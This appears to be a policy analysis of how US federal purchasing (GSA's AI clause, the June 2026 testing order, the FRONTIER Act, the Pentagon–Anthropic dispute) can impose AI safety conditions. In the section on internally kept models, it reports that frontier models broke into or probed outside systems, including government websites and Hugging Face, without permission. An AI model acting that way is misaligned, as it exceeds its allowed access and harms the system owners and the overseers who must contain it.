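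That limit applies only when a condition burdens a constitutional right, so some conditions can extend beyond the funded work. Johnson's order covered factories that made nothing for the government, and a company has no constitutional right to discriminate in hiring. Many AI safety practices, such as guarding model weights, are also conduct. A requirement to publish a statement about AI risk would be much easier to challenge because it involves speech.

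Vague wording is a smaller problem for a funding condition than for a criminal law. In *National Endowment for the Arts v. Finley* (1998), the Supreme Court upheld a law that told officials to consider "general standards of decency" when they awarded arts grants. The Fourth Circuit relied on that case in 2026 when it let Trump order agencies to end "equity-related" grants and contracts without defining the term. An agency could probably ask for "adequate" safety testing on the same reasoning. But a developer that had to certify its tests as adequate, and faced triple damages for a false statement, would have good reason to demand a definition.

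### Pressure through insurers, banks and cloud providers

Officials can also try to influence a company through the businesses it depends on, but *NRA v. Vullo* (2024) limits this method. The National Rifle Association (NRA) alleged that Maria Vullo, then head of New York's financial regulator, pressed insurers to cut ties with it because of its gun-rights advocacy. It said she told executives at the insurance market Lloyd's that she would overlook unrelated violations if they stopped insuring gun groups. The Supreme Court ruled unanimously that this conduct, if it occurred, violated the First Amendment. An official may criticize a group and try to persuade others to avoid it, but may not threaten a third party to punish or suppress the group's speech.

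Despite the ruling, the Second Circuit held in 2025 that Vullo was immune from the NRA's claim for damages because the law had not been clear enough when she acted.

An AI developer could rely on *Vullo* if an official threatened to end a cloud provider's federal business unless the provider dropped the developer for criticizing the government. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon also began over contract terms, and by June 2026 a court had temporarily blocked the government's measures against the company. *Vullo* would be much less useful against a published flow-down clause requiring cloud providers to check their customers' security, because the clause would not target anyone's speech. The developer could still argue, as Liberty Mutual did, that its own business was too far removed from the federal contract.

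### Two sample safety clauses

Two hypothetical contract clauses illustrate how these limits would apply. The first covers only what the government buys: "Before delivery, the contractor will test the model supplied under this contract for dangerous capabilities and give the agency the results." The second extends to the whole company: "While it holds this contract, the contractor will run the same tests on every model it trains, and will not release a model that fails."

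| | Model the government buys | Every model the developer trains |
|---|---|---|
| Presidential authority | Strong, because the tests concern the product | Doubtful without a statute |
| First Amendment | Low risk | Low risk for private tests, higher for the ban on release |
| Flow-down to a cloud provider | Reasonable if the provider runs the purchased model | Likely to be too remote |
| Reach | Perhaps only the government's version | All the developer's models |

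The clause for the purchased model is easy to defend. A buyer can ask how a product behaves before paying for it, and an agency that plans to use a model on its own networks has an obvious reason to know whether the model can write working cyberattacks. A court would not need a theory about lower costs across the economy to uphold the clause. The clause also stays within the federal program, as the rules in *Rust* did. Its weakness is that the developer could supply the agency with an older or specially restricted model and sell an untested one to everyone else.

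The company-wide clause is more vulnerable to legal challenge, mainly because of the Procurement Act. The best precedent for the clause is Johnson's order, which also covered work unconnected to a federal contract. The government could add that a developer with poor safety practices is an unreliable supplier, because a serious accident with one model could disrupt the developer's service to federal agencies.

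However, that argument has the same structure as the one for the vaccine mandate, a rule with a broad public purpose that also had some benefit for contractors' performance. The ban on release weakens the argument further, because it would control what a developer may sell to private customers and could easily raise the government's costs. Johnson's order also had decades of practice behind it and a law against job discrimination alongside it. In the DEI cases, the Fourth Circuit and Abelson both emphasized that the conditions required only what federal law already did, whereas a new duty to test every model would go beyond existing law.

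The ban on release also raises a harder speech question, because developers could argue that publishing a model's weights, or offering a model that writes text, is protected expression. The Supreme Court has not decided whether it is. If the developers are right, the ban would restrict what they can say to private customers as a condition of a federal contract, which is close to what the Court rejected in *Alliance for Open Society*. Dropping the ban and keeping the tests would remove much of this risk, but a developer whose model failed a test could still release it.

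A third option is to require developers to certify that they follow existing AI safety laws in all their work. The Fourth Circuit accepted a certification that covered all of a recipient's programs because it added no new duty. If a state already required testing, the certification requirement would add a federal penalty to the state rule, as FHA's agreements with the states were meant to do. It would have no effect where no law required testing. The agency would also have to enforce it using its own evidence to avoid delays like those in the Levittown case.

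### What a statute would change

The main objection to the company-wide clause is that the Procurement Act may not authorize it. Congress could remove that objection by passing a law that told agencies to buy only from developers that test all their models. It could also require the tests directly, even of developers that sell nothing to the government, which would make the contract condition much less important.

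Even a law limited to federal purchases can affect the wider market. Tillipman (2026), in *‘Voluntary’ Until the Government Is Your Customer*, gives the example of Section 508 of the Rehabilitation Act, which required agencies to buy computer technology that people with disabilities can use. Vendors found it cheaper to build accessibility into their ordinary products than to maintain separate government versions. AI developers might do the same with a required safety feature if maintaining a second version of a model were expensive, but they would be less likely to if the feature made the model less attractive to private customers.

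A statute would also be harder to undo than an executive order. Trump revoked Johnson's order, then 59 years old, on the second day of his second term, but contractors' duties toward disabled workers survived because they are set by statute. But a statute would still have to comply with the First Amendment. Congress wrote the funding condition that the Supreme Court struck down in *Alliance for Open Society*, and a law that made developers endorse an official view of AI risk would be unconstitutional for the same reason.

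## Safety and conduct terms in federal AI purchasing

Since October 19, 2026, a standard clause has governed many of the AI products that federal agencies buy. Like the narrower of the two sample clauses above, it covers what the government receives, not the rest of the developer's business. Its main purpose is to protect government data, but it also has terms about accuracy, bias and safety.

The clause comes from the General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts that other agencies can buy through. The law firm Alston & Bird lists the contracts GSA intended the clause for, including the Federal Supply Schedule, a large catalog of pre-negotiated deals. An agency that negotiates its own contract with a developer does not have to use the clause.

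### What the GSA clause requires

The clause covers government purchases of chatbots, AI agents and other products in which a large language model is a material feature, if the model receives or produces government data. It overrides any conflicting terms of service, according to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley.

The contractor must use "reasonable efforts" to make the model answer factual questions accurately and objectively and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete. The government may run automated tests for bias, truthfulness, safety, "unsolicited ideological content" and anything else it chooses. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that the government may also suspend use of the model at any time.

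The term closest to a safety condition is a duty to report. A contractor must tell the government within seven calendar days if a material change weakens a model's guardrails, such as its training to refuse to help with a cyberattack. The same deadline applies to changes that materially increase bias or make the model less truthful. A contractor that materially violates the clause must report the violation within 72 hours.

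Suppose a developer loosens its model's refusals on November 2. It must notify the agency by November 9, and the agency can then test the model and stop using it. But the developer can keep selling the loosened model to everyone else. The reporting duty sets no minimum standard for guardrails, and neither Will nor Wiley lists any duty to test a model for dangerous capabilities before selling it.

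The right to suspend is stronger than anything in FHA's agreements with the states, because the agency can act on its own evidence without waiting for another body's finding. But to use that right well, the agency has to be able to test a model. Tillipman, a procurement law specialist, argues that agency buyers generally lack the expertise, test environments and classified threat information to judge a frontier model's cyber capabilities. GSA has some help from the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which evaluates frontier models and agreed in March 2026 to support testing on the platform where agencies try out and adopt AI. An agency may still hesitate to suspend a model that its staff rely on every day.

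### How companies changed the drafts

GSA published its first draft of the clause on March 6, 2026. The draft covered AI that contractors used in their work as well as AI they sold to the government, according to Jenner & Block's *AI for GSA Contractors*. It could therefore have applied to an accounting firm that used a chatbot to prepare a federal audit. Industry objected strongly, and GSA issued a narrower draft in June. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) lists concessions to contractors, including trade secret protection and a chance to fix problems before GSA ended a contract for cause.

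The June draft still had a very broad flow-down requirement. *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare, 2026) explains that it extended through the entire LLM supply chain, including companies that had no part in the main contract. More than 75 comments arrived by the August deadline, and *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) describes complaints from both ends of that chain.

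Palantir, which sells software platforms that run other companies' models, called it irrational to hold a platform responsible for a model it does not control. It asked GSA to withdraw the rule and argued that the agency had no authority to issue a government-wide one. Nvidia was concerned about the publishers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Such a publisher might have no relationship with the government and never see government data. It could not meet the clause's requirements, so agencies would in effect be unable to buy products built on its models.

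| | June draft | Final clause |
|---|---|---|
| Companies bound through flow-down | Developers, operators, integrators and service providers | Subcontractors that handle government data |
| AI the contractor uses internally | Covered if used under the contract | Usually excluded |
| Political content | Ban on embedding "partisan or ideological judgments" | Reasonable efforts toward factual, objective answers |
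| Vetting of AI subcontractors | "Due diligence" | "Best efforts" |
| Suspension of a model | Until the contractor dealt with performance issues | At any time |

The final wording on suspension is stricter, so the contractors did not get everything they wanted. The exclusion for internal use does not apply if the contractor delivers the tool to the government or gives the government access to it, and a contracting officer can decide to include a tool that would otherwise be exempt.

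GSA largely accepted Nvidia's view on flow-down that "obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship". That rule is sensible for protecting data but poor for safety, because developers make the most important safety decisions, such as what a model should refuse to do and how thoroughly to test it, long before an agency uses the model. If a contractor downloads an open-weight model and runs it on its own servers, the clause does not bind the developer, which never handles government data, and the contractor has to answer for guardrails it did not build. The clause does bind the developer if the agency's questions go to the developer's servers.

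Companies also had some bargaining power. Several warned GSA that they might look for government business outside its contracts. In the earlier model, L, the loss from exclusion, stays low if a company can easily replace a GSA contract with one from another agency. A rule for every agency would remove that option but would need firmer legal authority.

GSA issued the clause as a deviation from its own regulations, which let it act before completing a formal rulemaking. The clause took effect less than eight months after the first draft. It remains policy only until GSA rescinds it or replaces it with a formal rule, which can happen just as quickly.

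### The "Preventing Woke AI" order

GSA's terms on factual answers came from a political dispute and had little to do with dangerous capabilities. In July 2025, President Trump issued Executive Order 14319, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government," which requires agencies to buy only models that follow "unbiased AI principles". The White House budget office then told agencies how to apply those principles, and agencies wrote them into contracts.

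The Energy Department went furthest of the agencies Tillipman discusses. It told its contracting officers to add a clause on unbiased AI to the relevant contracts and warned that a contractor could lose its contract for violating the clause. The clause applies to subcontractors at every tier, so it can bind a developer that sells to the department only through another company. The department also declared compliance "material" to payment. As with the 2025 certification on diversity programs, this wording can expose contractors to liability under the False Claims Act.

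GSA was more cautious. Its final clause mostly dropped the phrase "unbiased AI principles", although contractors must still supply documents and testing methods related to the principles on request. In *'Hallelujah': Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause* (Will 2026), Tillipman welcomes the change and says it reflects how technically and contractually unworkable the requirement was. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, supports testing for bias but does not know what "unsolicited ideological content" means. She worries that officials could use the phrase to reject a vendor whose model produces output they dislike. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thinks the final version still leaves some room for political misuse, though less than the drafts did.

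A president who wanted safety testing could use the same steps: an order, guidance from the budget office, a contract clause, and a flow-down requirement backed by the False Claims Act. The agencies have already shown that this process works quickly. The next president could just as easily keep the process and change its purpose. Even under GSA's existing "safety" testing provision, one administration might test whether a model helps users build weapons, while another might test whether it gives answers that officials consider harmful.

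### Voluntary testing under the June 2026 order

The federal government's main program for testing frontier models is voluntary. Since 2024, CAISI and its predecessor have evaluated models from OpenAI and Anthropic under agreements with both companies. Google, Microsoft and xAI joined in May 2026. By then, CAISI had completed more than 40 assessments, including some of unreleased models.

On June 2, Trump signed the order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Under it, the director of the National Security Agency decides which models are "covered frontier models", using a classified benchmark of their cyber capabilities. A developer can ask whether its model qualifies. The developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with other trusted partners, and help the government choose those partners.

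The order states that its section does not authorize a mandatory license or approval for releasing a model. According to Tillipman, that provision followed a dispute over whether voluntary review would become licensing. The White House canceled a signing ceremony hours before it was due to start, reportedly after objections from Trump's former AI adviser David Sacks and other technology leaders. Trump signed the order twelve days later, with the access period cut from 90 days to 30.

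Even full participation would leave large gaps. The benchmark measures cyber capabilities, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking might not qualify. In August, White House officials said the government would review only closed models, whose weights the developer keeps private, though this could change. The order gives the government time to examine a model but no power to hold back its release.

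Officials had other ways to apply pressure. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, writes in *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* that in June the administration effectively restricted the deployment of Anthropic's Mythos-class models and asked OpenAI to delay GPT-5.6. ARI calls this a licensing scheme in practice. Neither step can have been based on the voluntary framework, which was not due until August 1.

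### How purchasing could make the tests compulsory

Tillipman argues that the government can keep its promise not to license models and still make testing close to compulsory. Agencies can decide what to buy without licensing power, and the major frontier developers already sell to the government and want to sell more.

Tillipman describes three ways this could happen. Congress could write the requirement into a purchasing law. A president could order it, and agencies could turn the order into standard contract terms. Or individual agencies could favor developers that take part, without any general rule. For example, an agency might score bids out of 100 and award five points for having gone through federal testing. If two bids were otherwise equal, those points would decide the contract, even though testing was not required. Tillipman thinks such a preference can be more powerful at first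 than a formal requirement, because companies change their behavior before anyone announces a mandate.

She bases her prediction partly on two earlier programs. The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) began as budget office guidance on how agencies should approve cloud services. It soon became a practical requirement for selling those services to the government, and Congress later wrote it into law. The Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) grew out of a 2010 executive order on handling sensitive information. The Pentagon now uses it to require specified levels of security from defense contractors.

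Tillipman also uses Section 508, the accessibility law, to explain how a federal standard could spread to private customers. Vendors had to document that their products met Section 508, and other large buyers began asking for the same documents. A developer that had been through federal testing could likewise prove it to a bank or hospital. Contractors that use its models might demand proof too, since they could be liable if a supplier's failure made their own statements to the government false.

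Her examples show that a federal framework can become a requirement, but not how often this happens. She picked programs that did become requirements, and a fair test would also count the ones that stayed voluntary or disappeared. Pace also matters, because industry objections narrowed CMMC and delayed it for years, while frontier developers release new models every few months.

The record since June gives her argument only limited support. OpenAI said within days that it would give the government early access, which fits her view that large suppliers follow the customer's lead. TechTarget also warned that participation might become an unofficial requirement for companies with federal contracts. But the published accounts of GSA's clause do not mention a requirement to take part in the tests.

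The government also did not use the clause to enforce developers' own promises, though it had the chance. On September 29, the day after GSA updated the memo containing the clause's final text, Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed an accord on frontier model safety. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the accord commits the companies to internal controls, oversight teams, outside auditors and an independent committee to review the auditors' findings. GSA could have asked its AI suppliers to certify that they were keeping these commitments. That would have been easier to defend than a new duty because the companies had just agreed to the commitments, but neither Will's account of the clause nor Wiley's includes such a certification.

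### The problem of a classified standard

Tillipman objects to how the government designed the tests. If agencies start to prefer or require tested models, who can sell to them will depend partly on a secret threshold. The NSA's director can designate a model whether or not the developer asked. Developers receive the results only "as appropriate", and the order gives them no right they can enforce in court. A company that loses a contract can challenge the visible terms of the competition but may not be able to challenge the classified judgment behind them.

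Tillipman accepts that the test questions should stay secret, because developers could otherwise train their models to pass. But the government can hide the questions and still publish the standard, much as a driving examiner can publish the rules of the road without revealing the route. She would have CAISI publish a common method and approve outside assessors to apply it. The NSA would contribute what it knows about threats in a confidential annex. She cites a Wall Street Journal report that officials told CAISI to stop reporting publicly on its assessments in the week after Trump signed the order.

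Secrecy would also make the condition less effective. A developer that does not know the threshold cannot estimate the cost of complying or the expected penalty. It might take more care than the rule requires, or it might decide that the result is out of its control and spend nothing on compliance. Outsiders could not tell whether the tests were strict or whether officials had let a favored company pass.

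### ARI's proposal to make safety review a condition of contracts

In May 2026, three weeks before Trump signed the order, ARI asked the administration to make the link between testing and contracts explicit. Godoy (2026), in *AI labs should pass safety review to get US government contracts*, reports that ARI wanted the government to check frontier models for cyberattack and weapons capabilities before their public release, and to deny federal contracts to any company whose model failed. The proposed rule would apply to companies that spend at least $100 million a year on compute for training frontier models, or that earn at least $500 million a year from AI products and services.

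The proposal goes much further than GSA's clause. It would cover models the government had no plans to buy, and the penalty would apply to the whole company. It would therefore close the main gap in the narrower sample clause, but it would raise the same doubts about presidential authority as the company-wide clause.

The government might find the threat hard to carry out, because a model that is unusually good at finding ways into computer systems is also useful for defending them. The June order tells officials to help agencies, states and operators of critical infrastructure get access to covered models where appropriate. If the strongest model failed the review, the government would have to give up a tool that its cyber defenders wanted. A developer that expected the government to back down would have less reason to comply, as with the large builders and FHA.

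As well as proposing contract terms, ARI asked Congress for a permanent office in the Commerce Department to enforce the requirements. The office could act even against developers that did no business with the federal government. ARI's later paper sets out six minimum conditions for a federal framework, none of which depends on purchasing. One is that penalties for noncompliance must not be "subject to political whims". Contract penalties are especially vulnerable to this because officials have wide discretion over what they buy.

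### How much of a developer's business the conditions cover

Even if a clause like GSA's bound every major frontier developer, it would cover only the share of each developer's revenue that comes from federal sales. Counting only direct contracts understates that share, because agencies also get models through cloud platforms, resellers and software companies, and the developer may never sign a government contract itself.

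The effect of a clause limited to the government's version depends on the federal share of a developer's revenue. Suppose a developer has $10 billion in annual revenue, including $200 million from federal agencies. The clause would cover 2 percent of its sales. The developer would probably comply because doing so would cost little, but it could continue the other 98 percent of its business as before.

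A company-wide condition would cover all of the developer's work, but accepting it would cost the developer more. Leaving the federal market would cost it $100 million in profit. If the condition delayed releases enough to reduce private sales by 3 percent, or $294 million, complying would cost $147 million in profit. The developer would then do better to give up its federal contracts, even if the government caught and punished every breach.

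| Federal share of revenue | Largest loss of private sales worth accepting |
|---|---|
| 1% | 1.0% |
| 2% | 2.0% |
| 5% | 5.3% |
| 10% | 11.1% |

These limits assume that cheating is always punished and that profit margins are equal on federal and private sales. If the chance of punishment were 50 percent, the limit for a developer willing to cheat would be half as high. The limits would also be lower if compute were scarce, because a developer that lost its federal customers could sell its capacity to private ones.

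On the other hand, revenue can understate the government's leverage. Private customers may treat federal approval as a sign of quality, and a developer may fear that officials will punish it in other ways. Tillipman points to Anthropic's contract dispute, in which the government ordered agencies to stop using the company's technology and other developers saw what could happen if they defied it. A developer with only 2 percent of its sales at stake might accept a burdensome condition, though its decision would then depend on threats that aren't in the contract.

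### Models that developers keep for internal use

Purchasing terms can also fail to cover models that a developer never sells. Developers test their newest models for months before release, and they can use a model in their own research without offering it to anyone.

Such models can cause harm outside the company. In September 2026, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI disclosed that their models had broken into or probed outside systems without permission. OpenAI's models had accessed US and Australian government websites. On September 25, OpenAI paused training of its most capable models, and three days later it said it would not release its newest model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of safety concerns. Rules that apply only to products on sale would not cover GPT-6.1 Astra while it remains unreleased.

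GSA's clause does not cover a developer's own use of an unreleased model. Even the broad March draft would have covered it only if the developer used the model to perform a federal contract. Under the June order, a developer decides whether to offer the government access, and the 30 days come before the model goes to outside partners. If the developer has no plans to share the model, that period may never begin. ARI's May proposal also dealt with review before public release.

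A contract could require a developer to test every model it trains, including those it does not release, and to report any that break into outside systems. The agency would find compliance hard to check because, although it can test a model it has bought, it may not know that an internal one exists unless the developer or an employee discloses it. Outside evaluators with access to the developer could help, and Anthropic and OpenAI promised in September to provide such access.

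### The FRONTIER Act

Congress could regulate these models directly. The main House bill on frontier developers, the FRONTIER Act, would apply whether or not a developer sold anything to the government. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced it on July 23, 2026, with cosponsors from both parties. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), the bill's supporters want uniform national standards instead of differing state rules.

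The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. If, over three years, a developer had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development, it would have to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow the plan, and hire an independent auditor every year to check that it had. Catastrophic risks include a model helping to cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

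The plan would have to explain how the developer decides whether to use a model internally and whether to release it. It would also have to cover how the developer secures unreleased weights and responds to serious incidents, including loss of control of a model. The largest developers, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would face a further assessment by an organization licensed by the Commerce Department. The assessors would judge whether the safeguards were adequate, which would make it harder to pass just by publishing a document.

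The bill's computing threshold for coverage is a weakness because Commerce officials could raise it by regulation but not lower it. As training methods improve, developers can get the same capabilities from less computing, so a dangerous model could fall below the threshold. Officials would then need a new law to cover it. An agency writing a contract can define the models it covers by what they can do, and can change the definition in its next contract.

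Contracts are also faster than legislation. Obernolte's bill would give developers at least a year after it became law to publish their plans. Even if it had become law on the day he introduced it, the first plans would not have been due until July 2027.

Congress has shown little sign of moving that quickly. In late August, Representative Suhas Subramanyam was pressing for a September committee vote on the FRONTIER Act and for new language on containing AI models (Kelley, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*, 2026). He made the request after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In early September, LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) still listed the bill as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by September 17 (Saxena, *11 AI Bills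 Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). Senate Republicans blocked attempts that month to fast-track two other AI safety bills. The FRONTIER Act will lapse if it does not pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

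## The Pentagon's contract dispute with Anthropic

In early 2026 the federal government used its buying power to try to make an AI developer drop its safety limits. The Pentagon, which the administration calls the Department of War, wanted to use Anthropic's Claude models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic ruled out two uses, lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. When Anthropic refused to lift these limits, the Pentagon excluded it from defense work, and President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its technology.

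### From contract to exclusion

The fullest account of the dispute is the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) by Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. A Pentagon agency vetted Anthropic for 18 months before giving it a Top Secret facility clearance. In July 2025, the Pentagon signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million.

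Anthropic gave military users looser terms than it gave commercial customers. Military users could use Claude to analyze foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations. The two bans existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see what military users asked the model to do and had no technical means of enforcing the bans.

In fall 2025 the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its usage restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the two bans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough to select and attack targets by itself, and that existing law did not account for how much AI could learn about Americans. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

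On January 9, 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every Pentagon contract for AI services. When he met Amodei on February 24, he praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said he had many other suppliers who had never raised them.

Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept the term. Otherwise he would designate the company a supply chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners and other agencies. He also said he might use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without restrictions. Amodei publicly refused on February 26.

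The government then took four measures within a week:

| Measure | Effect | Court ruling |
|---|---|---|
| Trump's social media order, February 27 | All federal agencies must stop using Anthropic's technology | Lin blocked it |
| Hegseth's social media order, February 27 | Military contractors may do no business of any kind with Anthropic | Lin blocked it |
| Designation under a 2010 law, March 3 | Anthropic may not supply national security systems, directly or as a subcontractor | Lin set it aside |
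| Designation under a 2018 law, March 3 | The Pentagon and its contractors may not use Claude in the Pentagon's information systems | D.C. Circuit upheld it |

On March 5 the Pentagon's chief information officer told staff to remove Anthropic's products from all the department's systems within 180 days. The two sides were still negotiating that week. On March 4, Under Secretary Emil Michael, who had written the memo justifying the designation, sent Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

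### The California ruling

Anthropic filed two lawsuits on March 9 because Congress had assigned challenges under the 2018 law to the D.C. Circuit. On March 26, Judge Lin temporarily blocked the measures before her, and on August 27 she ruled for Anthropic.

Her main finding was that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech. Anthropic had to show that the Constitution protected its speech, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial reason for the response. The government could still have won by proving that it would have done the same without that speech.

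Lin relied heavily on officials' words. Michael complained in his four-page memo that Anthropic had acted in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press", and Hegseth accused the company of "arrogance" in his post. The Pentagon had also worked with Anthropic for about two years while the bans were in place, and nobody there raised a supply chain risk until the dispute became public.

Lin also found that the designation did not fit the 2010 law, which concerns the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system. Michael had warned that Anthropic might disable Claude during a military operation. But the undisputed evidence showed that Anthropic cannot alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has installed it, and that the Pentagon tests each new version first. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier in itself than other AI models whose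 inner workings are hard to inspect.

The government's other actions also made the fear of sabotage hard to believe. The National Security Agency and NASA began using Mythos, a new Anthropic model, in April, according to news reports that Lin cites. Lin accepted that the Pentagon could choose its own AI supplier but held that it could not impose such broad penalties on a critic.

### The D.C. Circuit's ruling

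On September 25 the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas applied the 2018 law, which defines supply chain risk more broadly. Its definition covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product to deny or disrupt its function.

Katsas held that the supplier's motives do not matter because the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it" (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*, 2026). The restrictions Anthropic trains into Claude had stopped the model from doing tasks for government users more than once. One case involved the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the commercial version. Lin noted that Anthropic had worked promptly to fix that problem.

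Katsas also cited a dispute over a military operation abroad. An Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in the operation, and Michael wrote that this made him doubt whether the company would let its software keep working. Press reports in the court record linked the episode to the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on January 3. Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding, and Amodei had told the Pentagon before the designation that the company did not object to the contractor's use of Claude.

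The two courts agreed on more of the technical facts than their rulings suggest. Lin emphasized that Anthropic cannot access an installed model. Katsas replied that Anthropic shapes every new version through training, and that the military cannot rely on AI systems "trapped in amber". Both points are true. The Pentagon's tests should catch a new model that refuses common military tasks, but they might miss one that refuses only in a rare combat situation.

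On free speech, Katsas concluded that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for rejecting an essential contract term, not for supporting AI regulation. Hegseth's ultimatum supports that conclusion, because it made the designation depend on whether Anthropic accepted the term. But Michael counted Anthropic's public statements against the company in his memo, which supports Lin's view. Both motives probably played a part.

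The contract term also explains removing Claude from military systems much better than it explains stopping a contractor from using it in an unrelated business. Lin had to judge that wider ban, while Katsas reviewed only the designation under the 2018 law. He wrote that he had "no quarrel" with her conclusions under the narrower 2010 law.

### The dissent and the request for a rehearing

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. The 2018 law lists "manipulate" alongside "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", so she read it as covering only deliberate subversion and deception, not "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026). She warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would also have to accept Hegseth's demands or risk a designation.

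Katsas has a reasonable textual argument, since Congress wrote "any person" in 2018 where it had written "adversary" in 2010. But his reading has few obvious limits, because most software companies restrict how customers use their products, and many change those products in updates. *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) criticizes the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words describe different threats.

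Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case on October 13. It argued that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The case was still open in mid-November (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Morse expects the full court to rehear the case because the D.C. Circuit has reversed rulings for the executive branch in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

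The government had appealed Lin's temporary order in April, but both sides agreed to pause the appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled. Both designations could therefore remain in dispute for years.

### Whether a supplier may limit a military customer

The Pentagon has a strong argument that it should not depend on a supplier that can restrict its tools, because commanders need to know in advance what a system will do. Michael said in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders had told him the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of the bans. If that is accurate, an officer might have had to wait for a private company's permission during an attack. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority's concern about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing operations to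 fail.

Another democratic argument is that voters can remove a president and Congress can question a secretary of war, but neither has the same control over a company's executives. The majority wrote that the president and the secretary "must determine how best to balance the competing risks" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*).

A Pentagon spokesman said in February that the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he said was illegal, or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. If so, the bans on these uses would have had little practical effect on the military, and its main objection was to letting a supplier set them.

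Anthropic, however, considered "lawful" too weak a limit. An agency might lawfully hold records on millions of Americans, too many for its staff to read, but a model could read them all and build a profile of each person. Anthropic also knew its model's weaknesses better than the customer did, and a supplier's warning that its product is not reliable enough for a task is useful to the buyer. If the government punishes such warnings, the next supplier has a reason to sign the contract and keep quiet about its doubts.

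The Pentagon could have protected itself without the designations. Lawfare argued that officials could end Anthropic's contracts, decline to renew them, or tell contractors on particular projects not to use the company. The majority replied that Hegseth could choose "a clean break" over a slow review of every contractor's use of Claude. That is a fair reason to remove Claude from military systems quickly, but it doesn't justify stopping a contractor from using it for unrelated work.

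### What exclusion cost Anthropic

Civilian agencies reacted almost at once. GSA suspended Anthropic's models on USAi, GSA's AI platform for agencies, and the Treasury and State Departments told staff to stop using the company's products. The Department of Energy's nuclear security agency issued stop-work orders.

The measures also worried Anthropic's private customers, and more than 100 businesses asked the company about them. One partner with an Anthropic contract worth millions of dollars a year switched to a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration, which has no role in military operations.

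Anthropic forecast that all the measures together would reduce its revenue from defense contractors and other Pentagon-related clients by 50 to 100 percent, and its total 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". The Pentagon agreement was worth at most $100 million a year on average. Even a loss of $2 billion would be 20 times that amount, so most of the forecast loss was revenue from other customers.

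The actual losses are much less certain. Defense News reports Anthropic's claim that the designation has already cost it billions, but the figure in Lin's ruling is a forecast of losses if all the measures stay in force. They were all in force for only about four weeks before she blocked most of them. The government argued that Anthropic's revenue growth in the spring showed it had not suffered, but Lin gave this little weight because her temporary order was protecting the company by then.

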